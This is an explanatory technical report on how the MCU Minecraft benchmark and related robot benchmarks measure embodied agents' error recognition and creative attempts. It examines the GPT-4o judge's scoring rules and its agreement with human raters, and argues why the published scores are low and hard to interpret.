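# Measuring error recognition and creative attempts in long-horizon embodied agents, and why the scores are low

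## The two abilities and the agents being tested

An embodied agent is a system that perceives a physical or simulated world and acts in it through a body, such as a robot arm or a video game avatar. Researchers mostly test such agents by counting how many tasks they finish. A few benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) also grade whether the agent noticed and repaired its own mistakes, and whether it tried anything inventive. One of these, MCU (short for Minecraft Universe), sets its tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up, craft and stack blocks.

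One MCU task is to build a snow golem, a snowman-like creature that throws snowballs at monsters. In one recording, the agent stacked two snow blocks and put a carved pumpkin on top, which is the right recipe, but no golem appeared. The agent never adjusted the pumpkin, and it left several unneeded snow blocks around the structure. *Towards Evaluating Generalist Agents* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the grades from the automatic judge, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The possible grades are None, Barely, Partially, Mostly and Completed. The judge gave the agent Barely for error recognition and correction and None for creative attempts, with the comment that no creative attempts or decorations were visible.

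### Policies, trajectories and long tasks

The part of an agent that decides what to do is its policy: a function, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Running the policy from a starting state $s_0$ produces a trajectory, the full record of one attempt,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T),$$

where each $s$ is a state of the world and each $a$ an action. In MCU the agent observes the picture on the screen and acts through key presses and mouse movements, as a human player does. The game runs at 20 frames per second, so a policy that acts on every frame makes 1,200 choices in a minute.

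The agent never receives the state itself. The MCU software logs the inventory and other game statistics, but only for scoring, so the agent has to read its inventory from the screen. It therefore got no message that the golem had failed. This was a silent error, meaning one that the agent must discover by looking. An error that the environment reports is a signalled error.

Building the golem is a small task, whereas a long-horizon task has many dependent steps, so an early mistake can spoil later ones. Zheng and colleagues divide mining a diamond into fifteen parts, from chopping a tree, through making wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, to mining the ore. A wooden pickaxe cannot mine diamond, so an agent that fails to make the iron pickaxe but continues anyway can search well for ore and still not get a diamond.

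### From noticing an error to finishing the task

MCU's criterion for error recognition is whether the agent "can promptly identify and rectify its mistakes". The judge gives a single grade for noticing mistakes, correcting them, and doing both promptly, which the golem example illustrates.

To rescue it, the agent would have had to notice that no creature had appeared and then find the cause. The cause is hard to find because the judge's description fits a correctly built golem. According to Sportskeeda, a gaming news site, the pattern works even sideways or upside down, provided that the pumpkin goes on last. Placing the pumpkin too early would produce the scene the judge described, though the judge could also have misread the video. If the order was the problem, the agent would have to choose the right repair, which is to take the pumpkin off and put it back. To do this, it would have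 to aim at the pumpkin and break it without breaking the snow underneath. The golem would appear, and the task would count as finished, only after the pumpkin was back in place.

An agent can fail at any of these points and produce much the same recording. One that noticed the missing golem at once but did not know the rule about the pumpkin could easily get the same "Barely" rating as one that noticed nothing. Three terms therefore need to be kept separate. Error recognition, in the strict sense, is noticing that an action failed or that the world no longer matches what the plan requires. Correction is the action that repairs the error. Recovery is reaching a state from which the task can continue, although in some benchmarks the word also covers finishing the task.

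An agent can also recover from an error while hardly recognizing it. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts robot failures by what it takes to undo them. The easiest level needs only a repeat of the failed action, such as a second grasp at an object that has not moved. A policy that reaches for the object whenever it is on the table will pass that test without really noticing the failure. At the hardest level, the robot has to clear away another object that now blocks the task. Repeating the failed action doesn't help there, and Liu and colleagues found that models that kept retrying often made the damage worse.

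Experiments on robots confirm that a system can detect an error and still fail to correct it. The system in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) raises an alarm when the robot's observations stop matching the state its plan expected, for example when the bottle that should be in the gripper is not there. When the robot simply planned again under its original instruction in response to these alarms, it avoided only 3.3% of the failures on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, and none on LIBERO-Plus, a harder variant. Given the same alarms, the full system, which uses the expected state to write a new instruction ("pick up the orange juice bottle"), avoided 11.6% of the LIBERO failures, but these were few because the underlying model already succeeded 97.85% of the time. LIBERO-Plus is the better test because the model failed on more than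 a quarter of attempts there, and even the full system raised success only from 72.60% to 72.98%. Some of the remaining failures may never have set off an alarm, so bad repairs may not account for all of them.

An agent can miss a real error or report one that isn't there, and *VLA-Corrector* (2026) measures these two failures separately. Its learned error detector caught 94.9% of the cases it should have caught, but only 61.1% of its alarms were genuine. An agent that acts on every alarm will often try to fix things that were not broken.

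An agent can correct an error and still fail to complete the rest of the task properly. In *Replan for Error Recovery*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) started models from saved situations in which something had already gone wrong. Qwen3.8-Max, a large commercial VLM, corrected the error in 58% of cases but completed the rest of the task to the benchmark's strict, error-free standard in only 27%. No other model had a higher completion rate.

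### Two meanings of creativity

MCU's creativity score covers any creative attempt that the judge sees, whether in what the agent makes or in how it works. For building a house, the judge's instructions give uniquely shaped rooms and distinctive furniture as examples. For digging three holes and filling one, the example is digging with different tools, such as bare hands or a pickaxe.

An inventive product is an unusual thing, such as a house nobody else would have built, and it need not solve a problem. An inventive solution is an unusual way of getting something done, typically by using an object for something it was not made for. It has to be both unusual and effective, the two conditions psychologists commonly set for creativity. One of MCU's tasks, trapping a zombie with a boat, is a borderline case. Boats are for crossing water, so this is an unusual and effective use of one, but the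 task names the boat, so an agent that uses it is following an instruction. The same move would be inventive if the task were only to trap the zombie.

The judge was rating the product when it gave the golem a None for creativity. A golem has a fixed recipe, which leaves little room for an inventive solution, and the judge noted the lack of decorations, which the task had not called for. Whether a plain golem shows a lack of creativity or just sticks to the task depends on which meaning of creativity is used.

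Inventive solutions, unlike inventive products, are also connected to error recovery, because a blocked plan can call for a different route and not just another try. Zheng and colleagues give the example of obtaining wool, which players usually do by killing a sheep. If there are no sheep nearby, a player can kill spiders and craft wool from their string, or trade with villagers. Crafting wool from string is only mildly inventive, since the recipe is part of the game.

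### Why a success rate shows neither ability

A success rate is the share of attempts that end with the goal met. In Liu and colleagues' notation, an attempt passes if $G(s_T, l) = 1$, where $s_T$ is the final state, $l$ is the instruction, and $G$ checks the final state against the goal without considering anything that happened earlier.

A pass may therefore come from an attempt in which nothing went wrong, which gives no information about recovery, and a fail may hide several good repairs followed by one unrepaired error. To study recovery, Liu and colleagues define a failure state $s_f$ by four conditions: an action by the robot has led to it, the goal is not yet met, simply continuing the current plan will not meet it, and some further sequence of actions would. Without the last condition, a benchmark would penalize agents for not recovering from states where recovery is impossible.

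On LIBERO's spatial tasks, the robot model OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 97.6% of the time from the normal starting positions but only 15.6% of the time from failure states in the same group of tasks. Some drop is expected, since Liu and colleagues collected these states from runs that had already gone wrong, but no one could have predicted its size from the 97.6% figure.

$G$ also fails to measure creativity, though for slightly different reasons. An inventive product is visible in the final state, but when the task is to build a house, $G$ checks only that there is a house, so a plain box passes as well as a castle. An inventive solution may leave no trace in the final state if it works, and it counts as an ordinary failure if it doesn't. Some of MCU's tasks, such as preparing a birthday present, have no agreed end state for $G$ to check.

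### The kinds of agent

Three kinds of agent recur in this research, and an "error" is a rather different thing for each.

Game policies learn from recordings of people playing. The basic one in MCU is VPT (Video PreTraining), which learned from YouTube videos of Minecraft by behaviour cloning, or training to copy recorded demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues tested one VPT agent trained this way and another trained further with rewards for obtaining diamonds. They also tested STEVE-1, which builds on VPT and follows written instructions, and GROOT, which is instructed by a video of somebody doing the task. GROOT can follow its video too closely. When asked to mine grass at its feet, it walked forward and made the mining motions there, because the grass in the video was in front of the player.

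The VPT agents got no instruction in these tests, which affects how to read their error scores. A VPT agent that starts with snow and a pumpkin in its inventory cannot know that it is supposed to build a golem, so it could not recognise a missing golem as an error.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and an instruction and output robot motions. Examples include OpenVLA-OFT, Physical Intelligence's π0, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, which is unrelated to the Minecraft agent GROOT. World action models do the same job but build on models that predict how a scene will change. Many of these systems output an action chunk, a sequence of motions that the robot carries out before the model processes new images. Their typical errors are physical, such as missing an object when grasping or knocking a bowl out of place. Because the same network interprets the images and controls the arm,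 it is unclear from a failed recovery alone whether perception or control was at fault.

VLMs used as planners leave movement to other software. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the model receives an image and calls one of four skills: pick, place, home (which returns the arm to its resting position) and done. For pick and place, it also marks a point in the image, which the software converts to a position in space before moving the arm. The model's own mistakes are therefore mostly errors of judgement, such as putting the toy on the plate when it belonged in the tray. When the arm blocks the camera's view of the table, as sometimes happens, the model should call the home skill and check a new image before doing anything else.

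Minecraft also has planners of this kind, such as Voyager, which acts through programs that the language model GPT-4 writes. Voyager reads its inventory directly from the game, whereas MCU restricts agents to what a player could see on the screen. Zheng and colleagues did not include Voyager in their comparison.

Error recognition and creative attempts are the two lowest of MCU's six scores for every agent in that comparison, including GROOT, the strongest.

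All of these agents are game policies trained on human play, so the finding may not extend to VLAs or to VLMs that plan. The finding also doesn't explain what causes the deficit. CraftJarvis' *MCU*, the benchmark's project page, attributes it to agents that "fail to adapt or revise strategies based on feedback" and describes it as a gap between current AI and human reasoning. That may be right, but in the golem recording the only feedback was that a creature did not appear, and an agent could have missed this, misunderstood it, or never known that a creature should appear.

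## Scoring a Minecraft recording on six dimensions

Software set up the world, ran the agent and reduced the snow golem recording to still images for the judge. CraftJarvis, the research team behind MCU, automated these steps because the benchmark has thousands of tasks, too many to set up and score by hand. The scores for errors and creative attempts depend partly on what the software gives the agent at the start and what it leaves out of the images.

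### Choosing a task and setting up the world

A tester picks from a list of 3,452 atomic tasks, which CraftJarvis sorts into 11 categories and 41 subcategories. An atomic task is a single activity, such as carving a pumpkin, finding a village or sleeping in a bed. The tasks come from the Minecraft Wiki, the game's data, older benchmarks and brainstorming with a language model. Testers can join atomic tasks with "and" or "or" to make compositional tasks, such as mining iron ore and fighting a zombie.

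In an atomic task, the agent starts with whatever the activity requires. For crafting an iron sword, it gets two iron ingots, a stick and a crafting table, so the test can show whether it knows how to craft even if it could never have found the iron. This also makes many atomic tasks short. An agent mining iron ore already holds a stone pickaxe and has ore a few blocks away, so it has skipped most of the steps where an early mistake could spoil a later step. Compositional tasks, and tasks that begin with an empty inventory, are closer to the long-horizon case.

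A language model writes the starting conditions for each task. It takes the task's name and produces a one-sentence description, a note on what the task requires, and a list of cheat commands, which create items and animals or change the weather in Minecraft. CraftJarvis gives the model worked examples. For trading for an iron helmet, the commands give the agent 10 emeralds and summon a villager who sells armour.

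The model must not give the agent the finished item, but it must provide more than enough of everything else. If a trade costs 10 emeralds, it should provide 20. In one example, the agent has to craft a crafting table, which takes four planks, and it gets 64. It also gets 16 loaves of bread, and the time changes to night, though neither is relevant to the task. An agent that wastes a few planks can therefore try again. In the ordinary game, running out of materials would make many mistakes impossible to repair, but that should seldom be a problem here.

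The next step is to check the set-up in the simulator. For a crafting task, a scripted bot enters the commands, looks up the recipe and tries to make the item. CraftJarvis's project page calls this check "self-reflection", the usual term for a language model reviewing and correcting its own output. The task can be done from any set-up that passes, but there may be only one sensible solution, or nothing that is likely to go wrong.

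Many tasks have a simple and a hard version, with the same goal in different surroundings. When the task is to sleep in a bed, the simple version places the bed outdoors and the hard version places it in a furnished room, where GROOT mistook other objects for the bed or walked out. The hard version doesn't involve more steps, so a drop in score mostly reflects the agent's difficulty with an unfamiliar scene.

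### What each agent knows about its task

Once the world is ready, the agent plays until the task ends or time runs out. The game is in survival mode, so the agent can die in lava, in a fall or in a fight. When it dies, it drops everything it was carrying and starts again near its original position, and the recording continues. CraftJarvis leaves the agent's internal memory intact after a death, so in principle the agent could take it into account and act differently.

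Agents differ in how much information they are given about their goal. The two VPT agents are given none, because they accept no instructions. VPT was trained to copy the key presses of Minecraft players in YouTube videos. The videos do not record those key presses, so VPT's developers first trained a separate model to infer them, using recordings by paid players. The first VPT agent therefore tends to do what people do in Minecraft. The second had extra training with rewards and tends to do things that lead towards diamonds. If either agent builds a golem, it is because a player with snow blocks and a pumpkin in the inventory would be likely to build one next.

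STEVE-1 can take a text instruction such as "build a snow golem", but GROOT needs a video. It learned from gameplay videos to extract a goal from one video and pursue it in another world. CraftJarvis recorded people doing each task from nine starting points (three worlds with three set-ups each) and showed GROOT one of these recordings. The recording gives GROOT much more information than STEVE-1 gets from text, since a video of a golem being built shows the order of the blocks and the moment when the creature appears. It also shows one way of doing the task, which may not encourage GROOT to try another.

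VPT (2022), STEVE-1 (2023) and GROOT (2023) are old by the standards of this field. They are also small, at about 248 million parameters each according to Wizwand's *Mine Blocks on MCU*, a third-party leaderboard. The same leaderboard includes JARVIS-VLA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model from March 2025 that builds on the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. Unlike VPT, JARVIS-VLA takes a written instruction.

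### What the judge looks at

AutoEval, MCU's automatic scoring system, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its judge. GPT-4o receives only one frame in 30, or one image for every 1.5 seconds of play at 20 frames per second, and has to infer what the agent did in between. A wall that changes shape between two images is easy to spot, but a misplaced block that the agent removes within a second may not appear in any image.

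GPT-4o also writes the marking criteria. CraftJarvis supplies six headings, five of them with a line of explanation. GPT-4o must keep this wording but adds rules for each task. CraftJarvis's documentation, *Automatic Evaluation Pipeline*, describes one file of criteria per task, so the judge can mark every agent's attempt at a task, such as building a gate, against the same rules. The golem grades illustrate the six headings.

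| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Grade for the golem |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress | Completion of the key steps | Partially |
| Action control | Absence of useless and redundant actions | Barely |
| Error recognition and correction | Mistakes that the agent promptly notices and repairs | Barely |
| Creative attempts | Anything inventive in the recording | None |
| Task completion efficiency | Reasonable time and little needless repetition | Barely |
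| Material selection and usage | Correct use of the materials provided | Partially |

CraftJarvis shows GPT-4o what kind of rules to write with three worked examples: building a house, decorating a tree, and digging three holes and filling one. Only the house example lists possible errors (misaligned walls and the wrong material). For the other two, the only rule under error recognition is "whether the corrected results demonstrate improvement and reduce flaws". This rule applies only when the agent has corrected something, so it doesn't help to score an agent that saw its mistake but could not fix it, or one that made no mistake.

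The fixed line for creativity is "any creative attempts exhibited by the agent during the task". In practice, this covers more than unusual rooms and varied digging tools. For the tree, GPT-4o has to consider colour, layout and symmetry, and whether the decorations are "diverse and abundant". An agent could therefore do well on creativity by decorating the tree well in a conventional way, but not by digging three perfect holes with a pickaxe.

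CraftJarvis's documentation describes the dimension more narrowly, as "innovative or decorative efforts beyond task requirements". An agent therefore has to add something nobody asked for, which could lower its other scores. A row of flowers around the holes might count as a creative attempt, but it might equally count as a redundant action under action control, and it would take extra time. Digging with bare hands, one of the suggested creative touches, is slower than digging with a good tool. GPT-4o probably resolves these conflicts differently from one recording to the next.

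### How the judge turns evidence into a score

For each dimension, GPT-4o must first cite evidence from the recording in up to 50 words, then score how far the agent's behaviour relates to the criterion, from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means not at all, 0.1 to 0.3 barely, 0.4 to 0.6 partially, 0.7 to 0.9 mostly, and 1 completely. An older version of the prompt used these words instead of numbers, and the published golem example still has them. The example's "Barely" for error recognition would be between 0.1 and 0.3 on the newer scale.

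CraftJarvis adds some rules to prevent obvious mistakes. The judge may not count the materials that the set-up provided as progress, and it has to ignore any text on the screen. If a task consists of doing both $a$ and $b$, or else $c$, its score is

$$s = \max\left(\frac{s_a + s_b}{2},\ s_c\right).$$

An agent that scores 0.6 on $a$, 0.2 on $b$ and 0.5 on $c$ gets 0.5, because the first route, the average of $a$ and $b$, gives only 0.4. GPT-4o has to apply this rule itself and report one overall score, so a tester who wants to know which part of a compositional task produced the errors has to read the written evidence.

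AutoEval can also compare two recordings of the same task. For each dimension, GPT-4o answers that A is better, B is better, the two tie, or both are bad. CraftJarvis tells it to choose a winner, ideally, on the four ordinary dimensions, but gives no such instruction for error recognition and creative attempts, presumably because recordings often contain neither. In the documentation's example, two agents build a gate. One wins on error recognition because it straightens a misaligned structure, and they tie on creativity because neither adds any decoration.

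In another published comparison, two agents had to build a pillar out of dirt. The first put blocks in the wrong place and left them there. The second stacked its blocks properly and, in GPT-4o's words, did "not make any noticeable errors that need correction". GPT-4o rated the second agent better at error recognition and correction. The second agent was clearly the better builder, but the recording contains no evidence that it could recognise an error.

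In the comparison, GPT-4o can at least favour the clean attempt. When it rates a single recording, it cannot mark a dimension as not applicable. It is told to give 0 for behaviour that does not relate to the criterion, so it could give the second pillar builder 0 for error recognition, but it might also give a 1 because the pillar is flawless. Neither score would measure the ability to recognise errors, and a mean over many recordings can mix such scores with those for real repairs.

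### Tasks with and without a checkable result

Many tasks, called programmatic, have a conventional success test in addition to the judge's scores. A script checks the result in the game's own records. For instance, a pillar must have at least five blocks, and an agent searching for a forest must spend the last ten seconds of the recording in one. For the golem, the script would report only failure, whereas GPT-4o rated progress "Partially" because the blocks were in place.

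Minecraft researchers call the remaining tasks creative, a term they took from an older benchmark, MineDojo. It means that no script can check the result from predefined game information, so it describes the measurement more than what the agent must do. Building a house and preparing a birthday present are creative tasks, and the tester has to rely on the judge's view of them. Building a golem is a programmatic task, but GPT-4o still gives it a score for creative attempts.

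The difference affects what a low creativity score can mean. An agent building a house can earn creativity credit in many ways, some of which would also improve the house. In a task like crafting a clock, the recipe fixes the ingredients, their positions and the result. The agent could be creative only by doing something extra or getting its materials in an unusual way, and its generous starting inventory gives it little reason to do the latter.

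### Scores on MCU-Turbo

Running thousands of tasks takes a lot of compute, so CraftJarvis also offers MCU-Turbo, a smaller set of 80 atomic and 20 compositional tasks with simple and hard modes. STEVE-1 scores much lower on error recognition and creative attempts than on task progress.

| STEVE-1 on MCU-Turbo | Simple mode | Hard mode | Relative change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task progress | 31.4% | 23.1% | −26% |
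| Error recognition | 13.1% | 6.9% | −47% |
| Creative attempts | 6.4% | 6.0% | −6% |

STEVE-1 does poorly on these tasks even in simple mode, where it gets less than a third of the available marks for progress. In hard mode, its progress score falls by about a quarter and its error recognition score by almost half. It got less credit for repairs even though unfamiliar surroundings might have been expected to produce more mistakes, and so more chances to repair them.

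Its creativity score hardly changes, perhaps because it was already so low. If the percentages are averages of the scores described above, where the smallest nonzero score is 0.1, then an average of 6.4% means that at least 36% of the simple-mode scores for creative attempts were zero. The true share is probably higher, since any score of 0.2 or more would require more zeros to keep the average that low. By the same arithmetic, at least 31% of the hard-mode scores for error recognition were zero.

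These figures don't distinguish an agent that often makes weak repairs from one that occasionally makes a very good one. Ten recordings that score 0.1 each have the same average as nine zeros and a single 1. The second agent would be more interesting, because it would have shown that it can make a complete repair.

CraftJarvis also ran a larger test on 90 atomic and 60 compositional tasks and published the results as charts. According to its project page, GROOT, STEVE-1 and the VPT agent with extra reward training handled simple tasks adequately but succeeded much less often when the tasks became more complex or the surroundings changed slightly. This fits the drop between STEVE-1's two modes. It also means that the low scores for repair and creativity come from agents that were struggling with the basic task.

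The project page also says that agents "lag significantly behind humans" on tasks that call for creativity and error recognition, such as building and fighting, but it gives no human score for either ability. In an earlier round of tests, CraftJarvis rated both people and agents with TrueSkill, a system Microsoft developed to match players in online games. TrueSkill models each player's skill as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and updates both after every comparison. The player's real skill lies between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$ with about 95% confidence.

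TrueSkill ratings are relative, so they can show that people play better than GROOT, but not whether a good human player, asked to craft a clock, would score 90% or 5% for creative attempts. Most people would presumably just craft the clock. Without human scores on the same scale, it is hard to know how much closer to 100% a competent player would get than STEVE-1, which scored 6.4%.

### From creative tasks to creative agents

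The first version of MCU, which CraftJarvis presented at a workshop in 2023, also included creativity as one of six scores, but it described the task rather than the agent. The other five were time consumption, operational effort, planning complexity, intricacy and novelty. CraftJarvis scored all six from 0 to 5 so that researchers could pick tasks that tested a particular ability.

Some of these could be calculated. Time consumption was the average number of frames a task took. Planning complexity was the number of steps and items in a diagram of how to reach the goal, plus the number of links between them. CraftJarvis defined the creativity of a task as "the size of the solution space", which is large for building a house and tiny for eating an apple. It found no practical formula for this, so it relied on human ratings.

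Error recognition also had a forerunner, called intricacy. An intricate task required precision, tolerated few mistakes, and needed an agent with "the ability to debug when something wrong happens". One example was activating a redstone circuit (Minecraft's version of electrical wiring). People again rated the task, so a high intricacy score meant that an agent would need to find and repair faults, but nobody measured whether it did.

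CraftJarvis sent a questionnaire to the Minecraft community to collect ratings for a later version. It included a quiz on the game, with questions such as which creatures can hurt the player, and only ratings from people who got at least 75% right counted. All 76 respondents passed. They rated each task for creativity, intricacy, novelty, time and visual variety.

By the 2025 version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, the six dimensions in the judge's prompt applied to the agent's behaviour. This improved on the 2023 version, which had mostly offered success rates and simple measurements, such as how far down an agent had dug, and had left better ones to future work. But the older ratings contained information that the newer scores lack. An average over all tasks counts a zero for creative attempts the same whether the task has a large solution space, where the zero is a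 missed chance, or is eating an apple, where it is close to inevitable.

### What later work has measured

Researchers still use MCU, but mostly for its tasks. No one appears to have published scores for error recognition or creative attempts for any agent newer than the 2025 paper. The published results are success rates, which have improved a good deal. Wizwand lists several agents' success rates for mining three basic materials.

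| Agent | Logs | Dirt | Stone | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VPT, with reward training | 5% | 35% | 25% | 22% |
| VPT, behaviour cloning only | 15% | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| STEVE-1 | 20% | 35% | 54% | 36% |
| GROOT | 56% | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 80% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

JARVIS-VLA is far more reliable than the agents from 2022 and 2023, at least at mining. The success rates don't show whether it is better at noticing that a block did not break and hitting it again, or just misses less often.

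*MineEvolve* (2026) makes the omission more striking because its whole purpose is to learn from failures. A language model plans the steps and STEVE-1 carries them out. After each step, software records whether it succeeded, what changed in the inventory, what type of failure occurred and whether the agent was making progress. After repeated failures, the system writes a "remedy" and revises the rest of the plan. For example, if the agent could not craft a tool because it had no crafting table, the system inserts a step to get one.

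*MineEvolve* tests its method on 70 tasks from MCU, ranging from wooden tools to diamond equipment. Unlike most of MCU's atomic tasks, these are long-horizon, and the agent normally starts with an empty inventory. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, *MineEvolve* reports success on 54.9% of attempts overall and 40.2% on the harder groups. DEPS, an older planner, achieved 31.7% and 11.9% with the same language model and low-level agent. The strongest competitor, Optimus-2, achieved 51.7% and 35.7% with a different low-level agent.

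Those gains are good evidence that the system as a whole works, but they don't isolate error recognition. The system also stores and reuses successful procedures, which would raise the success rate even if it never repaired an error. It can also notice errors more easily than MCU's agents because it receives structured information about the game state as well as the picture. For example, *MineEvolve* receives an error signal when a crafting table is missing, which GROOT would not get.

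Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead built their own chains of Minecraft tasks for *MC-EvoBench*, in which a script checks every stage. Their comparison also includes VPT and STEVE-1. Across 12 chains, STEVE-1 passed 8.4% of the stages, the better of two VPT variants passed 4.1%, and an agent that did nothing passed 1.5%. Scoring by stages gives partial credit without relying on a judge's opinion, but it doesn't measure repairs or creativity. Many runs got stuck collecting wood or on the first crafting steps, and Song and colleagues point out that this often left the abilities needed for later stages unobserved.

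## Checking the judge and reading a low score

STEVE-1's 6.4% for creative attempts is an average of GPT-4o's judgments of many recordings. To check whether people who know the game would judge similarly, CraftJarvis collected 500 recordings of agents and people playing 60 tasks, and asked 20 expert Minecraft players to spend an hour each judging them. The players compared pairs of recordings and also scored recordings one at a time. GPT-4o's judgments matched theirs very closely on the pairs and less closely on the single scores, and the gap was widest for creativity.

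### Comparing two recordings

The players watched recordings of two attempts at the same task side by side. On each of the six dimensions, they chose from the same four answers as GPT-4o: A, B, a tie or both bad. CraftJarvis kept only the pairs in which the players preferred one recording, which left 236, and checked whether AutoEval had given that recording the higher score.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of AutoEval's picks that the players agreed with) and recall $R$ (the share of the players' picks that AutoEval also made):

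$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect judge gets 100 and a coin toss gets about 50.

| Dimension | F1 on pairs | Correlation with players on single recordings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task progress | 84 | 0.78 |
| Action control | 96 | 0.76 |
| Error recognition | 86 | 0.68 |
| Creative attempts | 100 | 0.63 |
| Task efficiency | 92 | 0.75 |
| Material usage | 91 | 0.70 |

The "91.5% alignment with human ratings" in the paper's abstract is the mean of the six F1 scores. It means that when people saw a winner, GPT-4o usually picked the same one, not that GPT-4o and the players gave the same score 91.5% of the time.

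Removing the ties and the "both are bad" pairs makes the test easier, especially for error recognition and creativity, because in many pairs neither recording will contain a repair or anything inventive. A judge could report a difference in those pairs where there is none, and this test would not catch it. CraftJarvis also doesn't say how many of the 236 pairs had a winner on creativity. If only 20 did, a judge that got all 20 right could still have a true accuracy as low as 83%, at 95% confidence.

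Accuracy also varied by task type. GPT-4o got an F1 of 100 on survival and exploration but only 62 on crafting, where the important details are small. MiniCPM, an open model, got 80 on crafting.

### Scoring one recording

For the single scores, CraftJarvis collected 227 ratings over about 50 tasks and calculated Pearson correlations. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Of the six dimensions, creativity has the best F1 and the worst correlation.

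Both can be true because the two recordings in a pair always show the same task, whereas the correlation runs across tasks. Suppose GPT-4o scores houses generously and crafted items such as clocks strictly. It could still order every pair correctly, but its scores across these tasks would not match the players' scores. The correlation also includes near-ties, which the pairs left out. MCU's published averages run across tasks, so the correlation is more relevant to them than the F1 is.

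Neither test checks whether the scores are at the right level. If GPT-4o gave every recording half the marks that people gave it, its F1 and its correlation would both be perfect, but every published average would be half what it should be. *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that judge videos of robots and hands, also reports the mean squared error, which such a shift would increase. CraftJarvis has the players' scores but hasn't published their averages next to GPT-4o's, so we don't know whether the players would have given STEVE-1, for example, 3% or 12% for creativity.

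The correlations for the two lowest dimensions also rest on fewer ratings than the total suggests. A correlation $r$ from $n$ ratings has the test statistic

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}},$$

which determines the p-value. Working backwards from the published p-values gives an $n$ of about 104 for task progress, 84 for error recognition and 70 for creativity. Averaging several ratings of the same recording might explain why none of these is 227, but not why creativity has a third fewer than task progress. Perhaps the players left a dimension blank when they saw nothing to rate. If so, the validation leaves out the recordings where a judge has to decide what "nothing" is worth.

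With 70 ratings, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are 0.46 to 0.75 for creativity, 0.55 to 0.78 for error recognition, and 0.69 to 0.85 for task progress. These intervals overlap, so GPT-4o may not be worse at judging creativity than at judging progress.

### How well people agree with each other

Scores from two players who rated the same recording correlated at 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity. CraftJarvis does not report this correlation for error recognition.

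This disagreement limits what any judge can achieve. A player's rating is partly a view that other players share and partly personal taste, and a judge can't predict the taste. If two players correlate at $\rho$, then even a perfect judge, which always gave the shared view, would correlate with one player at only

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}.$$

The ceiling is 0.83 for creativity and 0.91 for task progress. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes this kind of ceiling from a lower benchmark, which is how well a typical person agrees with the others. GPT-4o comes close to the lower benchmark on both dimensions, with 0.63 against 0.69 for creativity and 0.78 against 0.83 for task progress. People therefore share most of its apparent weakness on creativity.

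More raters would raise the highest correlation the judge could reach with the average human rating. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe a street looked, and single ratings had a reliability of 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the highest correlation a model could reach was 0.74. By the same calculation, the average of three players' creativity ratings would have a reliability of 0.87, and the highest possible correlation would be 0.93.

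Such comparisons can make a model look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that researchers often compare the judge with a pooled human rating, which is less noisy, but compare people with one another's individual ratings. If CraftJarvis pooled its ratings before calculating the 0.63, GPT-4o is further behind a human rater than it looks.

The choice of raters also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable. MCU's raters were expert players, and casual players, or people who mostly build, may not find the same things creative.

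### Recordings in which nothing went wrong

Even a judge that agreed perfectly with people would need a rule for recordings that contain no error. Suppose an agent makes 100 recordings, 40 of which contain a visible error, and it repairs the error in 10 of those. If a repair earns full marks and an unrepaired error earns none, the agent's score depends on what the other 60 recordings earn.

| Treatment of error-free recordings | Calculation | Score |
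|---|---:|---:|
| They get zero | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| The tester leaves them out | 10 / 40 | 25% |
| They get full credit | (10 + 60) / 100 | 70% |

Only the 25% measures how often the agent repairs an error. It is a conditional score, which counts only recordings that give the agent an opportunity to show the ability. A clumsier agent that makes errors in 80 recordings and repairs 20 of them would also have a conditional score of 25%. But if error-free recordings get zero, it would score 20%, double the first agent's score, and if they get full credit, it would score 40%, less than the first agent. Under the zero rule, an agent can raise its score by making more mistakes, and under the full-credit rule, it can score well without ever repairing one.

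MCU's prompts are unclear about which rule applies when an agent makes no errors. The rating prompt suggests a score of zero for a recording without errors, but GPT-4o's comparison of the two dirt pillars favored the agent that had made none.

The published averages narrow this down a little. STEVE-1 scores 13.1% for error recognition in simple mode, so at most 13.1% of its recordings can have received full marks. Either nearly all of its recordings contain errors, or GPT-4o seldom gives full credit for a clean one. If clean recordings get zero, STEVE-1's average score on recordings with a repairable error is 13.1% divided by the share of such recordings. That average would be about 26% if the share were one half. It would reach 50% only if the share were about a quarter, which is hard to believe of an agent that earns less than a third of the marks for progress. STEVE-1's score on recordings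 with repairable errors could therefore easily be twice the published average, but it is probably still not good at repairing them.

The same correction is harder for creativity because it is less clear what counts as an opportunity. An agent can put flowers next to almost anything it builds, so in one sense every recording is an opportunity. Counting only tasks with several sensible solutions shrinks the denominator a lot, but a tester then has to decide which tasks qualify.

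### Signs of a floor and of general competence

CraftJarvis ran STEVE-1, the two VPT agents and JARVIS-VLA on MCU-Turbo in both simple and hard mode. From simple to hard mode, error recognition fell by 41% to 47% for every agent. Creative attempts fell much less, by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, and all eight creativity averages lie between 4.3% and 6.4%.

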